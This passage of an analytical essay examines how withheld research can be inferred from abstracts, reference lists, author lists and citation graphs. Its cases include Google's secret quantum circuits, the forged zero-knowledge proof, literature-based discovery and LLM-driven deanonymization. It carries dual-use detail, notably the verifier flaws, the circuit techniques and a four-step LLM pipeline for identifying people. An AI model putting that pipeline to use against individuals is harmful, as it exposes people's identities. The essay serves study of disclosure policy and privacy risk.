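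Some readers may also have been able to reconstruct the withheld details easily. Urbina said the work was no different from what the company had done before, so another company with similar software might have needed only the idea. The abstract and any headline about the paper come close to stating that idea.

Ekins's slides list coverage of the paper by the *Economist*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC, talks to several governments, a phone call from the FBI, and approaches from companies with business ideas. Ekins credits the paper with getting people to take misuse seriously, but also asks in the slides whether it should have been published.

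### The al-Qaeda message

Ekins's doubt concerns what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, in which a warning gives someone the idea. The best-known evidence for it is a message of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, to its military commander, Muhammad Atef. He wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked biological and chemical weapons, for all their danger, until "the enemy drew our attention to them" with frequent warnings about how easy they were to make.

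The message comes from one of two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul after the American invasion of Afghanistan. The seller said they had been stolen from Atef's office, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Bergen quotes the same sentence in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, adding only explanatory words in brackets. This confirms the wording but not the document's origin, because Bergen was quoting from the same computer.

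The message's account of how al-Qaeda's interest began is less certain. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced that interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The West Point article suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how small an amount of anthrax could threaten Washington. But according to the same article, al-Qaeda already had a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s. Al-Zawahiri may have meant only that Western warnings made biological weapons seem practical, which would still be an attention hazard, though a smaller one.

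The warnings also differed from a technical paper's title, because a senior politician on national television reaches far more people and says explicitly that a weapon is worth having. The message is good evidence that a would-be attacker can find warnings encouraging, but it doesn't show that research metadata has the same effect.

The rest of the message is more relevant to metadata. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book on the subject, and he attached a list of books and journal articles that its references had led him to, in case Atef could find someone to get them. He also wanted to find a specialist to recruit, which he called the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward.

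Al-Qaeda's programme failed to produce a weapon. It began with a few thousand dollars, and its first microbiologist could not obtain the materials he needed. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the group abandoned its laboratory when the Americans invaded in October 2001. A US commission later concluded that the work had gone further than intelligence agencies had thought.

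There seems to be no documented case of an attacker rebuilding a biological or chemical method from a public abstract. Bernstein and Lange did reconstruct an unpublished attack, but it targeted encryption keys, and they had source code and needed only computers. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, since a successful attacker would have reason to keep quiet. Partial publication has also been too rare and too brief to be much of a test. *Nature* and *Science* printed the H5N1 methods within months, and the botulinum sequence stayed secret for only fourteen months. The al-Qaeda programme is more informative, because its members had collected whole articles and books and still could not make a weapon. An abstract would have helped them even less, at least without a capable AI system to explain it.

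### Current US policy

The United States now tries to stop the most dangerous biological research before there is anything to publish. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 on dual-use research and dangerous pathogens. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes work that makes a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread and that could have serious consequences for society. Research that might produce such an agent can receive funding only after a new independent federal board reviews it. Experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's would need at least that review.

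The policy has much less to say about publication:

| Who | What the policy says about releasing information |
|---|---|
| Researchers | If a journal asks, they must describe in the cover letter their precautions, any conditions that their funder set on information, and the status of their institution's review |
| Research institutions | They must avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the security of research |
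| Journals | They should consider a review procedure for potentially dangerous work, and could examine such papers more strictly than usual |
| The federal review board | It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, without sensitive details |

A project's safety plan may also require researchers to tell a journal about the work before submitting a paper. The policy counts an information hazard among the possible harms to society, so reviewers can consider what a result would teach others. But it has no specific rule on titles or abstracts and does not order journals to delete anything. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the federal health agency ASPR, says the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

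The policy would probably not have stopped Urbina and colleagues either. It exempts purely computational research unless a country, institution or person on a list of concern is involved, and their molecules were chemicals rather than biological agents. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

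Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy looks at the likely consequences of the research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that scientists' reactions were mixed, and that even some who wanted tighter regulation feared the vague wording would make the rules harder to follow. The change also affects what outsiders can infer when they learn that a project is under review. A review triggered by a listed pathogen reveals little beyond the pathogen's name, but one triggered by the likely consequences reveals that experts expect a dangerous outcome. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review panels, so there is little experience yet of how much information about reviews will become public.

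Decisions about individual papers therefore remain mostly with publishers and the researchers' own institutions. Palgrave's *Editorial Policies* allow an extra round of peer review to assess the risk of misuse, and the publisher declines a paper if that risk outweighs the benefits. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for RAND's own biosecurity research. Reviewers score the probability and severity of harm from a project on five-point scales and place the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. A high-risk project may go ahead with limits on publishing its methods or data, which is essentially what the NSABB asked of *Science* and *Nature* in 2011.

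## Reference lists, earlier papers and citation graphs

A reference list can reveal a project's methods, because researchers cite the methods they used. They also cite rivals, background reading and methods they tried and dropped, and the list does not distinguish between these. In the invented project on refusals, nine of the forty references concern one narrow technique. Suppose a rival group thinks ten techniques are equally likely to be the relevant one, and that half of the papers relying on a technique cite work on it this heavily, compared with one in ten of the papers that don't rely on it. The nine references then raise the probability of that technique from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent. The rival group should try it first, although it is still probably not the relevant one.

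A team's earlier papers can supply what its reference list leaves out, because they show which methods the authors already knew. Citation indexes make both easy to search. They list the works a paper cites and the later works that cite it, so a reader can follow an idea backwards or forwards. (References can also help to identify an anonymous author, which is a matter for the next section.)

### Google's withheld quantum circuits

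The best-documented case of a team's earlier papers revealing a secret comes from cryptography. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, encrypted messages and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. A large enough quantum computer could break it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. The size of the machine needed matters a great deal to anyone planning to replace the cryptography. Researchers measure the attack's requirements mainly in logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time.

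At the end of March 2026, a team at Google and three other institutions announced that it had greatly reduced the computing resources needed for the attack, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). One version needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The lowest gate count published before then was about 200 million, with roughly twice as many qubits. Nobody has yet built a machine that could run either version. The team withheld its circuits, the exact sequences of operations, and published a zero-knowledge proof in their place.

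The proof does not cover the whole attack. Shor's algorithm spends most of its time on one operation, adding two points on the curve, which the Google version repeats 28 times. Each addition also needs 3 × 2¹⁶ gates to look up values in a table, so the total is:

gates for the full attack = 28 × (gates for one point addition + 196,608)

The team proved that it had a circuit for one point addition with at most 2.7 million gates and 1,175 qubits, and another with at most 2.1 million gates and 1,425 qubits. The resources needed for the full attack follow from the formula, which relies on methods that were already public. The estimate that a machine could find a key in about nine minutes after doing half the work in advance depends on further assumptions about hardware.

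To produce the proof, the team wrote a program that takes a circuit, counts its gates and qubits, and tests it on 9,024 pairs of points. The team then published cryptographic evidence that the program had accepted its secret circuit. The program derives the test cases from the circuit itself, so the team could not just pick easy ones. A circuit that gave wrong answers for more than 1 per cent of inputs would pass all the tests with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. A smaller error rate is acceptable because it would make Shor's algorithm fail at most 1 per cent of the time.

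Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the form of the proof leaked two facts: that the circuit performs ordinary reversible arithmetic on quantum data, and that the attack handles the key in blocks of several bits. They thought neither would surprise an expert. But the rest of the paper helped anyone who wanted to rebuild the circuit. It showed that only the point addition was new, gave the resources it needs, and stated that the memory required grows by about 4.5 qubits for each bit of the key. An outsider could confine the search to one operation and check any attempt against these figures.

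### A forged proof

In April the security company Trail of Bits published a proof with better numbers than Google's, and Google's verification software accepted it. The company's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that its researcher Keegan Ryan had exploited two flaws in the program that checked circuits, rather than finding a better quantum circuit.

The program did not check that each instruction in a circuit had a valid type. It used the type first to decide whether to count a gate and then to decide what the gate should do. Ryan could choose an invalid type that made the program skip the count but still carry out the operation.

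The program also failed to check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits. If all three are the same, the gate resets the qubit to zero. This erases information, which quantum gates cannot do, so Ryan was able to pass off an ordinary calculation as a quantum one.

The forged proof reported no Toffoli gates, although the circuit used almost six million. It also reported 1,164 qubits, slightly fewer than Google's smaller circuit. Google corrected the program. The flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims, but they show that a zero-knowledge proof is only as trustworthy as the software behind it. Ryan could find the flaws only because Google had published the program with good instructions.

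Trail of Bits also tried to infer what the secret circuit did. In published designs, the most resource-intensive step was division, and one common method needed an extra qubit for each of about 512 steps. A circuit as small as Google's would have to avoid this overhead. The inference was useful because it identified the difficulty, but it did not reveal how to solve it.

### How Schrottenloher matched the circuits

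On 1 June, two months after Google's announcement, the French researcher Schrottenloher published circuits that need similar computing resources. His paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), describes the designs in full and provides the code. He took the main idea from *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025), which a Google team had published the previous October. That paper concerns decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), a quantum method for solving optimisation problems, not breaking codes, but both tasks depend on Euclid's algorithm.

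Adding two points on a curve requires dividing one number by another, modulo a large prime. Earlier circuits did this with an extended form of Euclid's algorithm, which shrinks one pair of numbers by swapping, subtracting and halving, while updating a second pair that eventually holds the answer. Storing both pairs takes many qubits, and a quantum circuit must also keep enough information to undo every step.

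Khattar and colleagues separated the two parts. Their circuit first shrinks one pair, gradually freeing the qubits that held it, and records each step. It then replays the record on the second pair. Schrottenloher's version of the replay can also multiply or divide, without a separate multiplication afterwards.

For example, to multiply 3 by 2 modulo 7, the circuit starts with the pair (7, 3) and shrinks it in four steps. It then starts with (2, 0) and works back through the record, doubling where it had halved and adding where it had subtracted.

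| Step | Recorded operations | First pair after the step | Second pair after replaying the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap, subtract, halve | (3, 2) | (0, 6) |
| 2 | Halve | (3, 1) | (6, 4) |
| 3 | Swap, subtract, halve | (1, 1) | (6, 2) |
| 4 | Subtract, halve | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |

The last column runs from bottom to top and ends with 6, which is 3 × 2. Running the whole procedure in reverse divides instead of multiplying.

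Khattar and colleagues had applied the idea to polynomials, and Schrottenloher applied it to 256-bit whole numbers. He then added his own optimizations. For example, his circuits compare only the first 40 or 50 bits of two large numbers, which is almost always enough, and they use the fact that Bitcoin's prime is very close to a power of two.

The table compares the circuits, with the costs of the full attack calculated from the formula above. Google's gate counts are upper limits.

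| Circuit | Qubits, one point addition | Gates, one point addition | Qubits, full attack | Gates, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 1,191 | 81.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 1,208 | 72.5 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 1,441 | 64.3 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 1,462 | 57.7 million |

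Schrottenloher therefore used about 1.5 per cent more qubits and roughly a tenth fewer gates.

Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, congratulated him the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admits that the team had expected this, because anyone could work out what the proofs concealed by reading the team's earlier papers and putting "two and two together". Techniques that improve one quantum circuit tend to improve others, so keeping the elliptic-curve circuits secret would have meant keeping the DQI work secret too.

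### What the records pointed to

The clue was in the abstract of *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*, where Khattar and colleagues wrote that their improvements also applied to "Shor's algorithm for the discrete logarithm", the algorithm that breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. The programme entry for a 2026 physics talk with the same title repeated the sentence.

The Google paper's reference list was much less helpful. Its 337 entries do not include the paper by Khattar and colleagues, an omission that may have been deliberate. One entry is the original paper on DQI, and someone who looked up later works citing it would have found the right paper, but nothing marks that entry as more important than the other 336. The author list was a quicker way to find it, since Babbush, Gidney, Khattar and Zalcman worked on both papers.

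Outsiders looked at the team's earlier work almost at once. In early April, Simon (2026) asked a cryptography mailing list, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, whether anyone had reviewed the result. Marcel Tiepelt replied that the methods were probably similar to those in a 2025 paper on breaking RSA. Gidney wrote that paper, so Tiepelt had identified the right researcher, but the main idea was in a different paper.

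Schrottenloher's reference list has 21 entries, and Gidney is an author of seven. Those seven include the DQI paper and two designs for adding numbers that Schrottenloher used, but also a paper he cites mainly to show how far the resources needed to break RSA have fallen. If his text had been private, a specialist could have guessed some of his methods from the list, but would still have had to work out how they fitted together.

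It is hard to tell how much the announcement itself helped. The DQI paper had been public for almost six months before the announcement, and nobody had published an elliptic-curve circuit nearly as efficient. One appeared two months after the announcement. This suggests that knowing the result was possible made a difference, but it is only one case, and Schrottenloher was already an expert on the problem, having recently co-written the paper with the lowest published qubit count for the same attack.

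### The dispute over zero-knowledge disclosure

Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly. He gives three reasons to expect the same failure elsewhere, even without revealing earlier papers.

Announcing a secret solution attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred. He mentions that people were setting up a public contest to improve the circuits because of the Google paper.

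Knowing that a solution exists can also help others find it. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Within days of the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had expressed doubt, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, that withholding the circuit would help much once other groups knew that a smaller one existed.

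Finally, a proof published under a team's name shows who holds the secret. If quantum computers able to break codes already existed, Gidney writes, it would be "idiotic" to announce that only you knew how to drastically reduce the resources the attack needs, because someone might use violence to get the method. Bostrom calls this a knowing-too-much hazard. A team could avoid it by publishing the proof anonymously, but would then lose the credit.

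The argument for Google's approach is that companies and governments need to know roughly what resources an attack would require to decide how quickly to replace their cryptography, but they do not need the circuit. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, add that unsupported estimates can also do harm, because the value of a cryptocurrency depends partly on public confidence. A proof lets sceptics check the estimates themselves. Babbush and Neven urged other teams to adopt the method, which Google had developed after talking to the US government.

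The proof did achieve this, at least after Google fixed the software, but secrecy was the weaker part of the plan. An attacker cannot use the circuit until someone builds a suitable machine, so withholding it is useful only if it stays secret until then. Google aims to finish replacing its own vulnerable cryptography by 2029, and many cryptocurrencies may take longer. Two months of secrecy were almost useless when the wait is several years.

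Secrecy would also have had to keep the result from the attackers most likely to own such a machine. In the mailing-list discussion that Simon began, Jeffrey Burdges argued that a state-backed group could always hire people who would eventually reproduce the result. Aaronson at first compared the situation to the secrecy around nuclear fission in 1940, but the security experts he most respected told him that their field had decades of experience and the answer was to publish.

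Trail of Bits makes a more limited criticism. An ordinary embargo ends with full disclosure, usually a month or so after a fix, and defenders then learn from the details. A zero-knowledge proof can persuade people to install a fix, but it does not replace that later disclosure, and it prevents others from improving the work. In April, Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, told the mailing list that a proof was arguably stronger verification than peer review. By June, Ivezic (2026) was arguing in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that Schrottenloher's open circuits were what security planners had needed from the start.

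### Literature-based discovery

Schrottenloher connected two areas of research that had developed separately. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that a reader can search for such connections systematically. His example was Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. Some papers reported that patients had unusually thick blood and sticky platelets, while others reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups of papers did not cite each other, and nobody seemed to have proposed fish oil as a treatment.

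In "Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge", Swanson connected research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome. A 1989 trial with 32 patients found that fish oil delayed attacks in people with the primary form of the disorder, but not in those whose symptoms came from another disease. A missing link in the citation graph could show that the two literatures were separate, but Swanson had to read the papers to see that they belonged together.

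In 2019 Tshitoyan and colleagues automated part of the search in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They trained a program on about 3.3 million abstracts to give similar numerical codes to words used in similar contexts. They then looked for materials that no abstract had described as "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity) but whose codes were close to that word's code. To test the method, they repeated it using only abstracts published before a given year. The program's top fifty suggestions were on average eight times as likely as other unstudied materials to appear in thermoelectric research within five years.

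That test measured how well the program predicted what scientists would study next, rather than what would work. Predicting what they would study may be more useful for guessing the subject of a private project. But the program predicted the behaviour of a whole field, so it could miss a project that is secret because its idea is unusual.

More recent systems use far more information. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2025), Gu and Krenn used the concepts and citation records of 21 million papers to predict which pairs of concepts that nobody had yet studied together would later attract many citations. In most of their experiments, the model ranked a successful pair above an unsuccessful one more than nine times out of ten. That accuracy would not be enough to identify a secret project's topic. If the project combined one of 10,000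 possible pairs and the model ranked it above 90 per cent of the others, about a thousand pairs would still rank higher.

Language models can do better when they are given the question. In early 2025 Google tested its "AI co-scientist", a system of cooperating AI agents, on an unpublished discovery by José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London. The researchers had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They gave the system a short description of the problem, and within two days it produced five hypotheses and ranked the researchers' own answer first.

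This is close to inferring a private result from its abstract and its authors' earlier work. The system's input included a 2023 paper by the same group, which had already reported that these pieces of DNA take the tails of viruses to spread. The missing step was that they could use tails from many different viruses. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces. The test was still favourable, because people who knew the answer had written the description, and an outsider might not have known which question to ask.

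Such systems are less reliable when they combine evidence than when they report it. Kosmos, which Mitchener and colleagues introduced in late 2025, reads about 1,500 papers in a typical run and also analyses data the user supplies. Independent scientists judged 82.1 per cent of its statements about the literature to be accurate, but only 57.9 per cent of its statements that combined evidence into an interpretation. An analyst using Kosmos to infer a secret would depend mostly on such interpretations.

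Errors matter less when a computer can check each suggestion. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents tried to improve the circuit for one elliptic-curve point addition. Justin Drake co-wrote both this paper and the Google paper. A program tested every entry, and participants could build on each other's work. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, and lower scores were better.

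The best score fell from 10.75 billion to 1.50 billion by 26 July 2026, compared with 2.99 billion for Google's circuit. The contest's task was easier, because one of the two points was an ordinary number rather than quantum data. But Long and colleagues also built a version suitable for the full attack, with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates for each addition, both lower than Google's and Schrottenloher's figures.

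The participants used the record-and-replay method from the DQI paper and many other published techniques. By July they could also read Schrottenloher's paper, so the contest does not show what AI agents could have inferred from the original announcement alone. It does show how quickly people with AI agents can recombine published ideas once they have a precise target and an automatic test. For private research on an AI model's safeguards, only people who can use the model have such a test.

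There seems to be no public case of a citation graph alone exposing a hidden capability. In each successful example, a person or program read at least the abstracts, and usually the full papers. A graph shows that two works are connected but not why, so its main use is to suggest what to read. Intelligence agencies may have had unpublished successes, but the Google case gives some reason to doubt this, because the reference list omitted the most important paper and the people most likely to find that paper were specialists who already knew the team's work.

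### China's restrictions on CNKI

At least one government, China's, has limited foreign access to a large part of its country's research literature. In March 2023 the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's main academic database, told universities and libraries abroad that it would suspend some services from 1 April. The suspension covered theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, but many foreign subscribers kept access to journal articles. CNKI cited Chinese rules on sending data abroad that had come into force in September 2022.

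The clearest official evidence of a security motive dates from June 2022, when China's internet regulator opened a review of CNKI. The regulator said the database held important data on defence, telecommunications and other industries, and sensitive information about major projects and key technologies. Subscribers around the world could search the database, so the concern resembles the argument for classification by compilation. But the regulator did not identify any secret that a foreign reader had pieced together.

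In May 2023 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that American think tanks had helped provoke a wider campaign against foreign access to Chinese data. The think tanks had used open sources for reports on subjects such as the Chinese military's purchases of AI chips. The *Journal*'s account supports the idea that officials feared the mosaic effect, but it is weaker evidence about CNKI, because the work on chips relied on procurement records rather than academic papers.

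Privacy may also have been a motive. When the regulator finished its review in September 2023, it fined CNKI 50 million yuan for mishandling personal information. The choice of what to withdraw fits more than one motive. A thesis often describes equipment, methods and funding in more detail than a journal article, so restricting theses makes sense if the aim is to protect technology. But statistical yearbooks mostly contain figures on the economy and population, so restricting them suggests a broader wish to control what foreigners can learn about China.

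## Author lists and anonymous authors

Most researchers have public careers, so a reader who sees a private paper's author list can look up their expertise and use it to guess the paper's subject. Someone who knows the subject can also often guess who wrote the paper.

If the invented project on refusals had released only its four authors' names, the most obvious clue would be their unusual mix of skills. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 AI safety papers concern biological misuse, and half of those have a virologist as an author, compared with 1 in 100 of the rest. A virologist's name then raises the probability that a paper concerns biological misuse from 2 per cent to about 50 per cent. The probability is no higher because virologists also work on harmless projects, such as a model that predicts hospital admissions.

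A new co-author usually reveals more about a paper than a regular one. Suppose two machine-learning researchers who have published together for ten years write a paper with a virologist they have never worked with before. Readers learn little from seeing the two researchers' names together again, but they can infer that the pair probably wanted a virologist for this project in particular. The date of their first joint talk with the virologist would also suggest when the project began.

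If an author list includes a company's engineer, readers may infer that the group tested that company's model. A change of affiliation can be just as informative. If a university researcher who studies model updates takes leave to join a company, and two colleagues from the same small field follow, a rival can guess what the company is working on before it publishes anything. All these clues weaken as author lists grow, because a company report with two hundred names may include a virologist who contributed very little.

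### Inferring nuclear programmes from names

The best-known inference of this kind dates from the Second World War. British intelligence officers asked the physicist Rudolf Peierls, through an intermediary, how to find out what Germany was doing about atomic energy. In an American Institute of Physics oral history, Peierls recalls suggesting that they follow the movements of certain physicists, starting with Werner Heisenberg. The officers replied that this was peculiar, because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record that he had left the country. Peierls was horrified and decided to see what he could learn from publications.

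Each semester, a German physics journal printed the lecture list of every university. Peierls trusted these lists because people at a university would have noticed if it advertised lectures that nobody gave. The lists showed almost all the German physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. Similar lists from Britain or the United States would have looked very different.

There were a few exceptions. Heisenberg was not lecturing, and a student in Leipzig had thanked another professor for help with a paper on a subject that would have interested Heisenberg. Peierls also noted who was summarizing papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation for an abstracting journal, and one of them was Karl Wirtz. Peierls compiled a list of people who were probably involved and concluded that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

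This conclusion was right, since Germany never came close to building a bomb. The names can also be partly checked. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* describes how the Allies took ten German physicists whom they suspected of atomic weapons work to an English country house in July 1945 and secretly recorded them for six months. Heisenberg and Wirtz were among the ten, but so was Max von Laue, who had not worked on the project, so detention alone doesn't confirm involvement. Peierls admitted that he had missed some people, and nobody seems to have counted how many he named wrongly.

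Analysts now do similar work with software. According to Exchange Monitor, an analyst at the International Atomic Energy Agency told a 2015 conference that the agency extracts authors, titles and affiliations from technical publications. The agency uses them to work out which countries are involved in nuclear activities, what material they are using and whom they are working with. *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment* (Kas, Khadka and colleagues, 2012) uses publication networks to compare countries' nuclear weapons capabilities. *Dynamic Network Analysis of Nuclear Science Literature for Research Influence Assessment* (2023), from a US national laboratory, examines how such networks change over time.

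There seems to be no public count of how often these inferences have been right, and no documented case in which an analyst inferred a secret AI programme from author records and later had it confirmed. Peierls's success shows that the method can work, but people are more likely to retell successes than failures. He also had an unusually good basis for comparison, because he knew how a large bomb programme had changed academic life in Britain and America.

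### Identifying people from a few details

Deanonymization means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to the person behind it. Much of the early research concerned medical records. For *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It included each voter's name, postal code, birth date and gender, and hospitals' supposedly anonymous records often included the last three. There were about 365,000 possible combinations of these three details but only 54,805 voters, so most voters had a unique combination. Someone could therefore match a hospital record to a name. According to Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, this way.

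Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the three details were probably unique for 87 per cent of Americans. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and found 63 per cent. To identify someone from a unique combination, an attacker also needs a list that links those details to names.

A later test measured actual identifications. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that 579 volunteers in a public genome project had given their postal code, birth date and gender. Sweeney's team put names to 241 of them, and the project confirmed that 97 per cent of these names were right, counting nicknames. This figure is the precision, the share of an attacker's identifications that are right. The recall, or the share of all targets correctly identified, was about 40 per cent.

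An attacker can also use details that don't seem identifying. In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of about 480,000 subscribers without their names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) calculated how much an attacker would need to know to pick out a subscriber's record. Eight ratings with dates accurate to two weeks were enough for 99 per cent of records, even if two of the eight were completely wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68 per cent.

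Narayanan and Shmatikov's program gave more weight to films that few people had rated, because sharing an obscure film is stronger evidence than sharing a popular one. It accepted a match only if the best record stood out clearly from the second best. When they tried it on a few dozen users of a public film website, it matched two of them to Netflix records. Both matches were statistically very strong, but there was no way to confirm them.

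A combination of research interests can help identify an anonymous author, much as a combination of film ratings can help identify a viewer. Thousands of people study language models and thousands study viruses, but few have published on both, and even fewer have also written about software updates.

### Identifying a paper's authors

In *Cracking double-blind review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to identify the author of a research paper from its text and the names in its reference list. The largest test had 2,070 possible authors, so a random guess would be right about 0.05 per cent of the time.

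| What the program received | Papers attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| References, without the authors' citations of their own work | 43.3% |
| First 512 words of the text | 49.7% |
| All references | 54.3% |
| First 512 words and all references | 60.5% |
| Full text and all references | 73.4% |

Reference lists are often public when the paper is not, so the first and third rows matter most here. Deleting authors' citations of their own work, the usual precaution, lowered the program's accuracy by only 11 percentage points. Authors also have habits in citing other people's work.

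Several conditions made the test easier than a real search. The true author was always on the list, and naming any one co-author counted as success. Bauersfeld and colleagues selected authors with about a hundred papers or more. They split the papers between training and testing at random rather than by date, so the program could have learned from a later paper on the same project. When they limited each author to 25 papers, accuracy fell to 57.0 per cent. With that limit in place, raising the number of possible authors from 2,070 to 5,292 reduced accuracy only to 56.4 per cent. For an attacker, having enough earlier work by the right person seems to matter more than having few possible authors.

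A title and abstract contain much less information. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave two language models the title and abstract of a paper that had appeared after the models' training, along with five names. One was a real author, usually the last on the paper, and the other four were rivals. The results depended heavily on how Gloire and Mitra chose the rivals:

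| Who chose | Where the four rivals came from | Real author ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Researchers in any field | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Authors of related papers, according to Semantic Scholar | 42.3% |
| Llama 3-70B | Authors of related papers, according to Semantic Scholar | 40.4% |
| Llama 3-70B | Authors of more closely related papers, from OpenAlex | 37.0% |
| Twenty graduate researchers | Authors of related papers | 11.0% |
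| Random guessing | Any | 20.0% |

The human result is a poor baseline for the models, although Gloire and Mitra stress that the models did nearly four times as well as people. Each participant judged five papers, and random guesses on 100 papers would score as low as the participants' 11 only about once in eighty attempts. Participants ranked the real author last in 39 per cent of cases, almost twice the rate expected by chance, so something about the task or the scoring probably worked against them. They also judged only machine-learning papers, whereas the models' papers came from many fields, and the models did somewhat worse on computer science than on medicine. Chance is a more informative baseline, and the models did about twice as well as chance when the other candidates were experts in the same area.

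The drop from 68.5 to 42.3 per cent suggests that much of the models' success came from matching a paper's topic to a person's field. Even so, they could often tell people in the same field apart. They did about equally well with the most and least published authors, so fame does not explain the result.

Gloire and Mitra had first asked the models to name likely authors without a list, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. The attack therefore needed a shortlist. This requirement gives little protection to a paper like "Durability of Refusals in Biology Assistants", because a rival could compile a list of plausible authors from a few conference programmes. Neither model was trained on data from after 2023, and current models might do considerably better.

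### Searching the web for a person

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify people without a shortlist. They chose 338 users of the Hacker News forum whose identities were known because they had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They then summarised what each user had posted, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web.

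The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and declined to guess for the rest, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on scientists who expected privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, and 33 of them had described their past research. The agent named 11 of those 33. Lermen and colleagues judged nine of the names right and two wrong, but could not fully verify this because no true names were available. This smaller experiment is more relevant to private research than the one with forum users, because the main clue was a description of a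 project. A scientist may describe an unpublished study in general terms and still be the only person whose earlier papers fit.

To find out why the method works, Lermen and colleagues built a second system without web search, which matched LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts in four steps:

1. Extract: a language model turns each person's posts into a short list of facts, such as jobs, places and interests.
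2. Search: the system converts each list into a numerical code and finds the 100 accounts whose codes are closest to the target's.
3. Reason: a language model picks the likeliest account from the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the stronger model gives a confidence score, and the system discards matches below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer identifications but fewer mistakes.

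The system found 45.1 per cent of the 987 targets at 99 per cent precision. Without the reasoning step it found 4.4 per cent, and a version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's method found 0.1 per cent. Language models therefore helped most with comparing a hundred similar people, which used to require patient work by a person.

These figures probably overstate recall for people who are trying to hide. Someone who links a forum account to a professional profile is not being careful, and the edited summaries still included employers and universities. Lermen and colleagues argue that precision should fall less than recall, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about an ordinary profile.

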